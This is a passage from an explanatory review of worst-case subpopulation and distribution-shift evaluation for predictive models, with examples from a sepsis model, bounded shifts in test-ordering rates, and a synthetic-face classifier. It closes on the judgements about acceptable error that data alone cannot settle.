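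Subbaswamy and colleagues tested it on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from a hospital that ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of emergency patients, while a second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%. On the first hospital's curve, the worst-case subpopulation had an ordering rate of 23% at α = 0.39. The accuracy estimated at that point was close to the model's actual accuracy at the second hospital, which fell within the 95% confidence interval. This comparison used new data but tested only one point on the curve.

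The evaluation set had 10,000 patients, about 2.1% of them with sepsis. At α = 0.05, the worst-case subpopulation would contain 500 patients, only about 10 of them with sepsis, because the method keeps the disease rate fixed. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that small values of α require large datasets, and that a smoothed loss predictor can hide rare groups with high losses.

It can also be hard to tell which share is plausible. In the example from Thams and colleagues, doctors normally test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones, but in the worst case they test every healthy patient and no sick one. If the proportion of patients who are sick stays fixed, this implausible worst case arises at any share below 0.27.

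Thams and colleagues instead limit how far the ordering rule can change. They add the same number, between −2 and 2, to every patient's log-odds of having a test ordered. Testing rates fall to 27% for sick patients and 5% for healthy ones at −2, and rise to 95% and 73% at 2. Sick patients remain more likely to be tested, which makes the worst case more plausible.

Approximating the loss by a quadratic function of these changes makes it possible to search for the worst shift without giving a few examples very large weights. This method was tested on a classifier that predicts gender from synthetic faces, with 31 numbers describing changes in attributes such as baldness. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.4% under the shift it found, close to the predicted 86.3%. A search based on reweighting predicted 82.1% accuracy under its own worst shift, but actual accuracy was 88.9%. That search had apparently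 found a shift for which its estimate was poor, rather than the most harmful one.

The user still has to choose the size of the permitted change. Raising the limit on the length of the vector of changes from 2 to 8 increased the average loss of accuracy from 3.8 to 23 points. The result can also give false confidence if the list of changes omits one that later occurs.

### What the data cannot decide

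We can measure from data how large a group is, how well a model performs on it, how uncertain that estimate is, and whether training at a lower α helps. But someone has to decide which attributes matter, how small a group deserves protection and what error rate is tolerable. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest one standard for a tolerable error rate. They compared the sepsis model with qSOFA, a simple score that doctors already use, and found the model more accurate than qSOFA on the model's own worst-case subpopulations, at every subpopulation share.

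When some groups are harder to predict than others, modellers must also decide what "worst" means. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* raises this problem for groups of patients whose best achievable scores differ. If no model can get below a 30% error rate for one group, a baselined loss would treat that rate as perfect, though the patients in that group may not find it acceptable.

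Li and colleagues propose averaging the worst-case losses at several subpopulation sizes instead of choosing a single size. Setting the weights in that average still requires a judgement about how much each size matters.

In the clinic example, 200 of every 1,000 patients belong to the first two types and 800 to the third. Model B makes 28 fewer mistakes than Model A among the 200 and 68 more among the 800. Better estimates would make these numbers more precise, but the clinic would still have to decide whether the 28 fewer mistakes justify the 68 additional ones.
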